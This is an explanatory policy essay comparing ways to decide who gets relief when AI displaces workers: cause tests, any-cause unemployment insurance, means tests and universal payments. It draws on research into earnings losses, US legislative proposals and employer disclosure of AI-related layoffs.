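# Targeted or universal relief for workers displaced by AI

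## The ways of deciding who gets relief

Most rich countries pay people who lose their jobs, chiefly through unemployment insurance, which gives people with a sufficient record of work a share of their past pay for a limited time. As companies began to hand more work to AI, legislators, economists and AI firms proposed further payments for the people it might put out of work. Mass displacement has not arrived. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported in October that AI-related job cuts had been mostly in technology. But nearly 80% of Americans in a poll that month called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important. According to *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency thinks AI could eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years while a similar number of new ones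 appear.

People who agree that relief is needed disagree about who should get it. Their proposals are based on four rules, which a government can use alone or in combination. Two of the rules specifically concern displaced workers, who lose a job because the employer cut or closed the position, not through misconduct or choice.

### One worker, four rules

Maria, a hypothetical worker, answered billing questions for an insurance company until it cut her team from forty people to fifteen. She earned $800 a week. Her husband earns $70,000 a year, and they have $12,000 in savings. In the year before the layoff, the insurer introduced a chatbot for simple queries, sent some calls to a contractor abroad and lost a large corporate client.

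A cause test pays only workers whose job loss comes from a named cause, such as imports or AI. Maria would have to show that AI caused her job loss. The chatbot helps her case, but the contractor and the lost client hurt it. Her former employer holds the documents that might settle the matter, such as the budget memo behind the layoff. The wording of the test also matters a lot. One Senate bill, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, would make employers disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. Another, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, would forbid officials to demand proof that AI was the "sole or primary cause". Maria could perhaps prove that AI was a substantial factor, but she would almost certainly fail to prove that it was the sole cause.

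Any-cause relief supports all displaced workers, regardless of why they lost their jobs. To qualify, Maria has to show that the insurer laid her off and that she did not quit or get fired for something she did. She does not have to show that the chatbot played any part, so a letter from the personnel office would probably be enough.

A means test pays only people whose income or savings fall below a limit. Maria hands over bank statements and, if the test covers the household, her husband's payslips. The layoff matters only because it lowers the family's income, and with $70,000 still coming in she may well get nothing. A colleague who raises two children alone on the same wage has a much better chance, as does a badly paid cleaner who never lost a job.

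A universal payment goes to every resident or adult, with no test of job loss or income. Maria proves who she is and where she lives. Her husband gets the same payment, and so do the fifteen colleagues who kept their jobs. Somebody still has to decide whether children, recent immigrants and citizens abroad qualify. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the general point that even a programme aimed at universality involves contentious decisions about eligibility.

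"Targeted" can therefore mean two things. Targeting by cause depends on why Maria lost her job, and targeting by income depends on what her household has left. A well-paid programmer replaced by AI can pass a cause test but fail a means test, while the cleaner can fail the cause test but pass the means test. Officials need evidence about an employer's decision to run a cause test, and about a family's finances to run a means test. Any-cause relief falls between these targeted forms and a universal payment, because it requires a job loss but ignores the reason for the loss and the claimant's wealth.

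The labels used in public debate do not always match these categories. Semafor, a news site, describes one idea as a "universal basic income for workers displaced by the AI boom". *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, has suggested "some sort of UBI" to soften the effect on industries that AI wipes out. A payment that only displaced workers receive is any-cause relief or a cause-tested benefit rather than a universal income, and someone has to check the claims.

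### Two errors and the trade between them

Any rule short of a universal payment sorts people, and it can miss some whom the benefit should reach (wrongful exclusion) or pay some whom it should not (wrongful inclusion).

Suppose 1,000 workers in a region lose their jobs, 300 because of AI and 700 for other reasons. The government wants to pay only the 300. Officials cannot see causes directly, so they judge each case on imperfect evidence. In each cell of the table, the first number is the result if they accept fairly weak evidence, and the second is the result if they require strong evidence. All the figures are invented.

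| | AI cost the worker the job (300) | Something else did (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials pay | 270 → 150 (correct) | 210 → 35 (wrongful inclusion) |
| Officials refuse | 30 → 150 (wrongful exclusion) | 490 → 665 (correct) |

The stricter standard stops 175 mistaken payments but creates 120 mistaken refusals, because some workers who lost their jobs to AI have little evidence of it, while some other applicants have persuasive evidence. The government should keep the weaker standard if it thinks refusing a deserving worker is more than about one and a half times as bad as paying an undeserving one (175 divided by 120).

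Better evidence could reduce both errors at once, but the claimant often has to produce it. Administrative burden is the work of learning about a benefit and proving eligibility, along with any stress or stigma involved. For Maria, it might mean an afternoon on a government website, two weeks of letters to her old employer and some embarrassment. Fed Communities' *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?* describes how researchers timed calls to state unemployment offices and found waits of more than 30 minutes to reach a person.

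Some eligible people never apply for relief, or give up partway through. Take-up is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. If 100 people qualify and 60 collect, take-up is 60% and non-take-up is 40%. The 40 who don't collect count as wrongful exclusion just as much as people whom an official turns away by mistake, although no official sees their files. Demanding more proof can therefore exclude eligible people both by leading officials to reject them and by discouraging them from applying.

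The evidence from unemployment insurance fits this, though it only suggests causes. *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, 2026) looked at people who believed they were eligible but had not claimed. Many expected to find work soon, which is hardly a failure of the programme. Others mentioned the hassle of applying, a dislike of the programme or not knowing how to file. A larger group did not think they were eligible at all. They made up nearly two-thirds of people without a job who had worked in the past year and not applied, and the survey cannot show how many of them were right.

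Take-up also leaves out people who do not qualify under the rules, so a programme with very narrow rules could reach every eligible person and still miss most people in trouble. Cramer and Nunn therefore distinguish take-up from the recipiency rate, which is the number of people drawing benefits divided by the number of unemployed. In the median state that rate was 23% in 2024. The other 77% included many people who were ineligible because they had quit, earned too little or used up their weeks of benefits, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of eligible workers went without.

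All of this assumes some agreement about who should get the benefit. Suppose the government drops the cause test and pays all 1,000 workers. It has made 700 mistakes if it wanted to compensate victims of AI, but none if it wanted to help people through a job loss. Whether a universal payment goes to the wrong people also depends on its purpose. Mureithi distinguishes basic income as a safety net for people without work from basic income as everyone's share of the wealth AI creates. A cheque to Maria's still-employed colleague is a mistake on the safety-net view, but on the other view the colleague has as good a claim as Maria. Brookings makes a related complaint that people in the wider debate discuss ideas side by side even though they address very different problems on very different time scales.

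### How US unemployment insurance works

Most American proposals build on unemployment insurance, which the states run through 53 separate programmes under federal oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026) describes how it works. Employers fund it through payroll taxes. State taxes pay for ordinary benefits, and a federal tax of at most $42 per worker per year mainly pays for administration. Claimants must have lost their jobs involuntarily for economic reasons, must have earned enough beforehand, and must be able to work, available for work and looking for it. States measure past earnings over a "base period", which in most states is the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Varied unemployment insurance criteria make for uneven worker experiences* explains. In 2023 the sum required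 was $130 in Hawaii and $8,103 in Arizona, Cramer and Nunn note. Benefits typically replace between 35% and 55% of lost wages, so Maria might expect $280 to $440 a week. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, though the maximum can be as low as 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina. When a state's unemployment is high, a trigger (a rule that expands benefits automatically when an indicator passes a set level) can add 13 or 20 weeks, but no state qualified for this in fiscal year 2025.

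This is any-cause relief with a work-history test. Maria passes easily, but a graduate who never found a first job does not, and a self-employed translator whose clients have switched to software usually doesn't either. The earnings requirement works in the opposite direction from a means test, because it shuts out people who earned too little. Income limits are rare in the system. In July 2025, however, Congress barred states from paying certain federal unemployment benefits to people whose wages had exceeded $1 million over the year that counted for eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

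Dropping the question of cause does not eliminate wrongful inclusion either. The programme's estimated improper payment rate has exceeded 10% in 17 of the past 20 years. This measure is rough because it includes some underpayments as well as fraud and honest mistakes.

### Who favours which rule

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and work between March 2025 and March 2026, mainly to improve data and training. Proposals about income support became more prominent later in 2026.

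AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025), a guest commentary, makes the clearest case for a cause test. It calls for separate insurance for workers whom AI displaces. The senators behind the PREPARE Act, Republicans Jim Banks and Jon Husted and Democrats Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper, want the Labor Department to study such a programme, though that does not amount to endorsing one. A House discussion draft from June, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), lists a similar study.

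Several labour policy groups support any-cause relief. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* puts stronger unemployment insurance first and warns of eligibility problems in any programme solely for workers displaced by AI. The National Employment Law Project's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* argues against layering a new system on the old one. The Argument's essay rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders", a reference to the US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, which began in 1962 and lapsed in 2022. Senator Ron Wyden wants mainly to widen unemployment insurance, with an extra benefit for people displaced by technological change. Senator Mark Warner, who introduced the National Workforce Transition Fund Act, would use labour-market indicators to direct help. The AI company Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*,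 also gives priority to expanded unemployment insurance if job losses become serious. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* supports improving unemployment insurance but points out that it was not designed for long disruptions or for relieving poverty.

The economist Betsey Stevenson comes closest to income targeting. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports that she wants to redistribute AI's wealth towards the bottom and middle of the income distribution, which leaves open whether claimants would face a means test.

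Universal payments attract a stranger coalition:

- Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress, proposes payments to Americans generally, starting only if AI "meaningfully displaces" workers, as Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports.
- Elon Musk predicts and supports a "universal high income".
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, long a supporter of basic income, said in May that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, according to Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*.
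- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would turn to basic income if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour.
- Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, thinks it could cushion the disruption, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said the question deserves serious consideration.

Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute told Semafor that a basic income would be premature and too expensive. In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, Bandoch and Corinth (2026) prefer work incentives and training to a basic income.

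Some people want to combine rules. In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes insurance for AI-displaced workers and a small universal dividend that could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy.

### Amount, duration and funding

Eligibility rules determine who gets relief, but not how much they get, how long the payments last or who pays for them. Two governments could both choose any-cause relief, and one could pay Maria $150 a week for three months while the other paid her $700 a week for two years. Wyden's bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), has separate sections for the number of weeks, the share of wages replaced and the work-history rules.

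A tax on AI and a benefit for workers displaced by AI can each exist without the other. Funding causes the most confusion because the two seem to belong together. Warner's bill would raise money from AI infrastructure without requiring workers to prove that AI was the main cause of their displacement. Senator Mark Kelly would have the industry pay for a broader safety net, judging by the endorsements his office collected for the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The AI Frontiers commentary would charge heavy users of AI to fund a cause-tested benefit, while Bores would tax AI usage to fund payments to everyone. A government could also use general taxation to fund a benefit with a strict cause test. In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026). This suggested that AI companies might pay,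 but he did not specify who among the public would receive the money.

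## Deciding which losses to compensate

Before a government sets the size of a payment, it has to decide which losses to compensate. American employers made about 9 million layoffs a quarter in 2011, but Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, think that many and perhaps most job losses cause no great hardship. A smaller group of workers loses a lot of money over many years. A government considering relief for workers displaced by AI should therefore ask whether they are likely to fall into that group, and whether they have a better claim than others in it.

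### What displacement costs

The best-known evidence comes from Pennsylvania. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) matched workers' quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 with records about their firms. They selected people who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left during a mass layoff, defined as a fall of more than 30% in the firm's workforce from its late-1970s peak. A firm making cuts that deep is probably not just getting rid of its weakest staff. The researchers compared these workers with similar people who kept their jobs over the same years.

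Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced workers were still earning less than expected six years after the layoff. The gap equaled 25% of their old pay and showed little sign of closing after the third year. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job lost about a fifth of their expected earnings, while those who left the sector lost 38%. Losses were also larger around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was high, than around Philadelphia. The study only included people who had some earnings in every calendar year, so these figures mostly reflect lower pay in later jobs and leave out people who went years without work.

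Davis and von Wachter used national Social Security records to add up 20 years of lost earnings for men aged 50 or under who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after at least three years with a larger firm. They discounted future losses by 5% a year, since a dollar lost in ten years matters less than a dollar lost today. The men lost 1.4 years' worth of their old earnings if the national unemployment rate was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. Men laid off in an average year lost 12% of the present value of their future earnings.

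For a man on Maria's old wage of $800 a week, 1.4 years of earnings is about $58,000, and 2.8 years is about $116,000. Unemployment insurance at $440 a week for 26 weeks would pay him $11,440, less than a fifth of even the smaller loss. It pays people while they are out of work, but much of the loss comes later, as lower pay in the next job. Wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a new job at lower pay, is meant to address that later loss.

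Neither study includes much about people who lost a job they had only just started. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 7.4 million Americans displaced between 2023 and 2025, 4.1 million of whom had held the job for less than three years. Among the other 3.3 million, 66.1% had work again by January 2026. About 49% of those who had gone from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier.

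Surveys like this probably understate losses, because pay tends to fall before a layoff. In Pennsylvania, workers were earning about $1,000 a quarter less than expected just before they left. If Jacobson and colleagues had known only each worker's pay in the final year, their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50% smaller.

Some of the harm from losing a job is not financial. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from many countries and finds that involuntary job loss reduces life satisfaction, damages health and raises mortality by more than the lost income can explain. People who retire by choice usually fare much better. Cash payments, however well targeted, are unlikely to make up for all of this harm.

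### Do workers displaced by technology lose more?

If workers displaced by AI lose more than other displaced workers, that would be a reason to give them separate help. The closest evidence that they do comes from *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023), which used online job adverts to measure how quickly each occupation's computer and software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017. Displaced workers from the occupations where these requirements grew fastest lost the most earnings. Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss.

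The Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss* briefly describes the mechanism. Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job just as employers start asking for software she has never used. She cannot get another bookkeeping job, so she moves to a lower-paid occupation where her existing skills are still useful. Most of the extra loss comes from people who switch occupations in this way.

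This is good evidence that technology makes losing a job more expensive, but it is weaker evidence about people who lost their jobs *because of* technology. The bookkeeper's firm may have gone bankrupt for reasons unrelated to software. She is worse off because her occupation had changed by the time she looked for work, and she would have had the same trouble whatever ended her last job. Similarly, Maria and a billing clerk whose employer went under are applying for the same shrinking pool of jobs, yet a cause test would pay one and refuse the other. The finding is a better argument for extra help to everyone displaced from a fast-changing occupation than for help limited to those displaced by technology. *Technological Change and Insuring Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2025) reaches a similarly broad conclusion. In its model, the best policy combines retraining subsidies with more generous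 payments to unemployed workers than the United States currently makes.

*What happens to workers at firms that automate* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of automation. It uses a direct measure of Dutch firms' spending on automation (from 2000 to 2016, according to the paper's 2020 version). Firms tend to automate in bursts, so the researchers could track existing staff after a large investment. More of them left, and over five years the average worker lost wages equal to 9% of one year's earnings, mainly through working fewer days. Older workers and people at smaller firms did worse. Spending on computers had no such effect.

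The Dutch loss of 9% of one year's pay can't be compared directly with the 1.4 years in the American research, because the Dutch figure is an average across everyone who worked at the firm, including people who stayed and lost nothing. If one worker in ten bore the whole loss, each of those workers would have lost 90% of a year's pay. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the Dutch study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, found that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually. It also found that benefits made up only part of the lost wages, even in the Netherlands.

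Both studies cover technology that predates today's AI. The latest American survey, a rough check on more recent experience, shows no obvious penalty for office workers so far. In January 2026, 69.2% of long-tenured workers displaced from sales and office jobs had found work, against 65.2% of those from service jobs, and the differences between the main occupational groups were small. But the share still unemployed rose to 20.4% among people displaced from professional and related occupations. The survey combines layoffs of every kind, so its averages could easily hide a serious problem among workers displaced by AI.

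### Targeting the people who would struggle most

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. Some of the most exposed workers would cope quite well if they lost their jobs, so they are not necessarily the ones who most need help. A software developer and a records clerk might be equally exposed, but the developer would probably have more savings and more employers to apply to.

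Manning and Aguirre try to separate these cases by assessing exposed workers' "adaptive capacity", meaning how well they could get through a job loss and find other work. The Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026) repeats a Brookings estimate, based on this work, that 6.1 million American workers in highly exposed clerical and administrative roles would struggle to adapt if displaced. The estimate is not a forecast that 6.1 million people will lose their jobs.

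The displacement research gives some support to the general approach, because several predictors of a bad outcome, including age, job tenure and the state of the local economy, have nothing to do with why the job ended. In the January 2026 survey, 72.9% of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had found work, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Officials can check most of these predictors in existing records, without asking employers why they cut jobs or families for their bank statements. A government could, for instance, pay benefits for longer to older displaced workers or to people in depressed regions, regardless of why they lost their jobs.

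### Does society owe these workers something extra?

There is a case for treating workers displaced by AI separately even if they lose no more than other displaced workers. If AI makes the country richer but a minority of workers lose their jobs as a result, perhaps the people who gained should compensate them. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, traces this idea in trade debates to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who argued in 1939 that a government could tax those who benefited from lower tariffs and use the money to fully compensate those who lost. When John F. Kennedy proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance, he said that workers hurt by foreign competition should not have to bear "the full brunt of the impact". The Century Foundation has proposed extending that programme to job losses from technology, partly so that the economy's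 "winners" help the people left behind.

A government that signs a trade agreement knows some industries will shrink, so it is partly responsible for the losses that follow. Companies mostly adopt AI on their own initiative, although governments encourage it and could restrict it. The case for compensation is therefore weaker for AI than for trade if the duty to compensate comes from the government's own decision, but about as strong if it comes from everyone else's gains.

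The second view is hard to limit to AI, because other people gain from many changes that put workers out of a job. When a cheaper supermarket drives an older one out of business, shoppers benefit and the older shop's cashiers lose their wages. If benefiting from someone's loss creates a debt, the cashiers seem to have a claim too, and the argument supports relief for workers displaced by any cause.

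Gene Sperling, who ran the National Economic Council under President Clinton, objects to AI-only programmes in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. Such a programme, he argues, could give substantial help to software developers, who typically make over $130,000, while turning away someone who made $50,000 and lost the job for another reason. He also asks why, if one worker loses a job to automation, another to bankruptcy and a third to trade, only the third should get serious assistance.

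A cap on payments would answer part of this objection, since it would stop the developer from collecting a very large payment. But the worker on $50,000 would still get no special help. The objection is mainly to that exclusion, and it would apply even if developers and clerks earned the same.

Defenders of separate treatment can argue that governments routinely help some unlucky people and not others, and that a narrow programme is better than none. Sperling partly agrees. In the long run he wants support for displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs, but as a first step he would accept a five-year programme for those displaced by AI, paid for by AI developers and by employers that cut jobs while benefiting from AI. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely the narrow programme is to grow into the broad one.

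It may help to consider what insurance people would buy if they did not know what would happen to them. Most would want cover against a long fall in income, and I doubt many would pay extra for a policy that covered job losses caused by AI but not those caused by an employer's bankruptcy.

The argument supports basing compensation on the size of the loss, although special cover could still be justified if AI displaced workers in so many occupations at once that they could not find other work.

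### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) offers an economic reason, separate from fairness, to favour displaced workers over the public at large. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group.

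In one of their illustrative examples, scaled up to a wage of $100, seven identical firms compete. AI does a worker's task for $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits and loses the other $70. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, so each layoff reduces the firms' combined sales by $35. The firm that made the layoff loses only $5 of those sales, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

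The cost of fitting AI into a firm's work rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. A firm that considers only its own profit stops when that cost reaches $65, the $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales, and so automates 65% of its tasks. If the firms could agree to maximise their joint profits, they would subtract the full $35 of sales lost across all of them and stop at 35%. Both workers and owners are worse off at 65% than at 35%.

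Let *s* be the saving per task, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which automation gets harder. Each layoff reduces the firms' total sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*, where *w* is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend in the market and η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover. Each firm automates (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The joint optimum is (*s* − ℓ)/*k*, so each firm exceeds it by ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

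A payment tied to displacement raises η, which lowers ℓ and narrows the gap. A universal payment from general revenue goes to employed and displaced workers alike. It raises total spending, but a worker who loses a job still loses as much income as they would without it, so ℓ and the gap stay the same. The first row below uses the numbers above, and the others use the same formulas with different inputs.

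| | Sales lost per layoff | Share firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers recover 30% of lost pay | $35 | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| A payment to displaced workers raises this to 60% | $20 | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Everyone gets an equal payment instead | $35 | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Displaced workers recover 88% | $6 | 69% | 64% | 5 |

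In the second row, firms automate slightly more when displaced workers receive the payment. The gap still narrows because each layoff does less damage, which makes more automation worthwhile. To make firms automate less, a government would have to change what a layoff costs them. In the original example, a tax of $30 per automated task would bring automation down to 35%, and it is the only policy in the paper that closes the gap completely.

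The result depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. Davis and von Wachter estimate an average loss of 12% of future earnings, which would put recovery at 88%. This is the last row of the table, where the gap is only five points. AI could be harder on workers than past layoffs were, especially if it removed many similar jobs at once. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little rather than too much.

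Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume at first that owners spend none of their profits in the market. The gap shrinks when they relax this assumption. Their finding about universal payments applies to one design, an equal payment whose funding does not change the cost of automating, and they warn against applying it to every basic income. If an automation tax funded the equal payment, the tax itself would reduce automation.

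In the model, any payment that rises when a worker loses income is beneficial, so the rules do not need to test what caused the loss. Ordinary unemployment insurance works this way, and so does a means-tested benefit that grows as earnings fall.

### Harm without a layoff

AI can also hurt people who are never laid off. One such group is the students Sperling calls "pre-displaced," who trained for an occupation and find on graduating that employers have stopped hiring beginners. He cites a Stanford finding of a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, though other researchers dispute that finding. A late start can hold down a young person's earnings for years.

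These graduates lack the work history that unemployment insurance requires. One of the usual arguments for helping displaced workers also doesn't apply to them, because it is based on what Leibenluft describes as the distinct harm of having attained something and then lost it, and they never had the job. Whether that weakens their claim is debatable, since someone who has spent four years and a lot of money preparing for a career has lost something too.

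Freelancers have the opposite problem, because they had the work but nobody formally took it away. A translator may go from ten clients to three over a year without receiving a termination notice. An official would have to decide how large a fall in income counts as a loss, and how to tell a collapse in demand from a slow season or a decision to work less.

Some workers keep their jobs but earn less. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks and followed workers through US administrative records. Labour-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all kinds of workers. Technology that makes workers more productive predicted losses for older and highly paid workers, even though employment and total pay in their occupations rose. Statistics for a whole occupation can therefore miss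 losses among some of its workers.

Workers who keep their jobs at a struggling firm can also lose pay. In Pennsylvania, the earnings of people who survived a mass layoff fell behind those of workers elsewhere. Neither unemployment insurance nor wage insurance would normally help them, because they kept their jobs. Means-tested relief would reach those whose incomes fell far enough, and a universal payment would reach them all, along with the graduates and the freelancers.

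## Establishing whether AI caused a job loss

A government that wants to pay only workers displaced by AI has to define what it means for AI to cause a job loss, and then find someone who can tell whether a particular layoff fits the definition. The first task is hard because AI can lead to job losses in several ways, and the second is hard because the evidence may be in another company's accounts or in a manager's private expectations.

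### What "caused by AI" can mean

Most people probably picture software taking over a worker's tasks, as the chatbot did with some of the billing questions that Maria's team used to answer. Call logs from before and after would show this fairly well. But AI could also have cost Maria her job in other ways:

- A rival insurer uses AI to lower its prices and wins customers from Maria's employer, which then needs fewer clerks. No software has touched Maria's own work.
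- The insurer spends $5 million on AI for its underwriters and finds the money by shrinking the billing team.
- Managers expect a chatbot to handle most calls by next year, so they cut the team now. If the chatbot disappoints them they may hire again, but Maria has already lost her job.
- A clerk retires and the insurer never refills the post. This time nobody becomes a displaced worker, and the person who loses out is an applicant who never saw an advert.

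A cause test could cover all of these or only the first. A broader test relies more on evidence that neither Maria nor her employer has.

Layoffs also have mixed causes. Suppose the insurer has perfect records, which show that the chatbot took over the work of ten clerks, the contractor abroad took over the work of another ten, and the lost client had provided work for five. The insurer cut the 25 clerks with the least seniority. AI accounts for 40% of the cuts, but it isn't obvious which ten clerks lost their jobs to it.

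A lawyer might ask who would still have a job if the insurer had never bought the chatbot. The insurer would then have cut only the fifteen most junior clerks, so by this test AI caused the other ten job losses. But the contractor also caused those ten, because without the contractor the insurer would again have cut only fifteen. None of the three causes meets the test for the fifteen most junior clerks, since removing any one would still have left at least fifteen cuts. Whether Maria gets paid under this test would therefore depend on when she joined the company.

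Testing whether AI was a substantial factor in the layoff as a whole avoids this problem. All 25 clerks would probably qualify, because 40% is hard to call insubstantial.

### Two counts of AI layoffs

Two American counts rely on employers to explain their own job cuts, and the results are far apart.

Large employers in the United States must file advance notice of a mass layoff, called a WARN notice, under federal or state law. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and none blamed AI or automation. They gave reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy or relocation.

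The second comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. It counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reasons the employers give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The 2026 figure was 21% of the total of 692,510 cuts given in *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

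Timing explains part of the difference. New York's first year fell mostly in 2025, when employers across the country attributed only about 5% of announced cuts to AI. If the same share of New York filers had ticked the box, there would have been about eight. The expected number would be even lower if a few big companies made most of the AI cuts. Zero is still suspiciously low, but comparing it with 21% makes it look more surprising than it is.

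The New York form also misses many layoffs. According to SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, the state requires a notice only from employers with at least 50 full-time staff, and only if they lay off 250 people, or at least 25 who make up a third of the workforce at one site. If Maria's insurer employs 200 people in her building, her team's layoff needs no notice. Employers that do file have little guidance. The state never amended its layoff statute to include the question, according to National Law Review, so employers may be unsure whether they have to answer it, what counts as automation, and whether the question covers layoffs in which AI was only one of several reasons.

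Challenger's count has different weaknesses. It records announced cuts, some of which will take years to carry out. In November employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times the October figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's share of announced cuts rose from about 3% to 28% in a month, much faster than employers could have changed how they work. Much of the jump may come from one plan by Procter & Gamble, which said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later.

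The count is also small beside all job loss. Challenger has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023, and had attributed about 72,000 cuts to it by the end of 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics survey found 7.4 million displaced workers over the same three years. The comparison is rough because most layoffs are never publicly announced, but on this evidence employers publicly blamed AI for only about 1% of displacement.

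### AI washing

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts it would have made anyway. Attributing cuts to AI can make an executive appear to be planning ahead, whereas attributing them to weak sales may alarm investors. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests that an AI plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting if it can't specify which work will be redesigned. It also quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, who sees no sign in the data of AI replacing workers en masse.

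Challenger's totals fit the suspicion that employers are blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but don't confirm it. Cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%, while announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41%. Much of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92%, from nearly 300,000 a year earlier to 23,794. Without government, the total still fell by a little less than a quarter. AI may also have cost more people their jobs while better conditions elsewhere reduced other layoffs.

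Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, sees a change in the mix of companies citing AI. In November they included consumer products makers and insurers as well as technology companies, and he told reporters that they were tying AI to long-term plans for how work gets done. This makes their claims a little more credible, because outsiders can later check a detailed plan.

Employers also have reasons to hide AI's role. A company gains nothing by ticking a box on a state form, and may face questions from staff, unions and legislators if it does. When Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the New York disclosure in January 2025, she also wanted employers to provide access to training for workers they laid off because of AI. An employer that remembered the proposal might reasonably have worried that ticking the box would cost money.

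No payment to workers has yet depended on either count. If one did, employers' answers would depend on who funded it. If the government funded it from general taxation and accepted the employer's word, an employer could help its departing staff at no cost by saying that AI was responsible, and a union would press it to do so. New York's count would then probably soon rise above zero.

If the employer had to pay, it would have the opposite incentive. A New York bill, the "automation displacement protection act", would entitle affected workers to a ninety-day transition period with continued employment or equivalent wages, or to a retraining programme. Ninety days' pay at Maria's wage is about $10,300, so paying all 25 clerks without work for them to do would cost the insurer about $257,000. This would give it a strong reason to emphasise the lost client rather than AI. A levy on all companies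 that use AI would weaken this incentive, because an employer that reported a job loss as caused by AI would add almost nothing to its own bill.

Officials could audit employers' answers, but they would often have to examine employers' motives for a layoff. A memo explaining the decision might mention AI, falling sales and a target for labour costs. Managers would word such memos more carefully if they knew that money depended on the wording.

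### Disclosure laws

Several legislatures have tried to get better information by having employers state in layoff notices whether AI was a cause. None of the measures below pays workers a benefit, but a future relief programme could use their definitions.

| Measure | Link between AI and the layoff | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN form | Technology or automation "contributed" | In use since March 2025 |
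| California's SB 951 | AI or other automation caused it "in whole or in substantial part" | Signed September 2026, starts in 2027 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | AI or another technological change is connected to it | In force since October 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | It was substantially due to AI replacing or automating the work | Before Congress |

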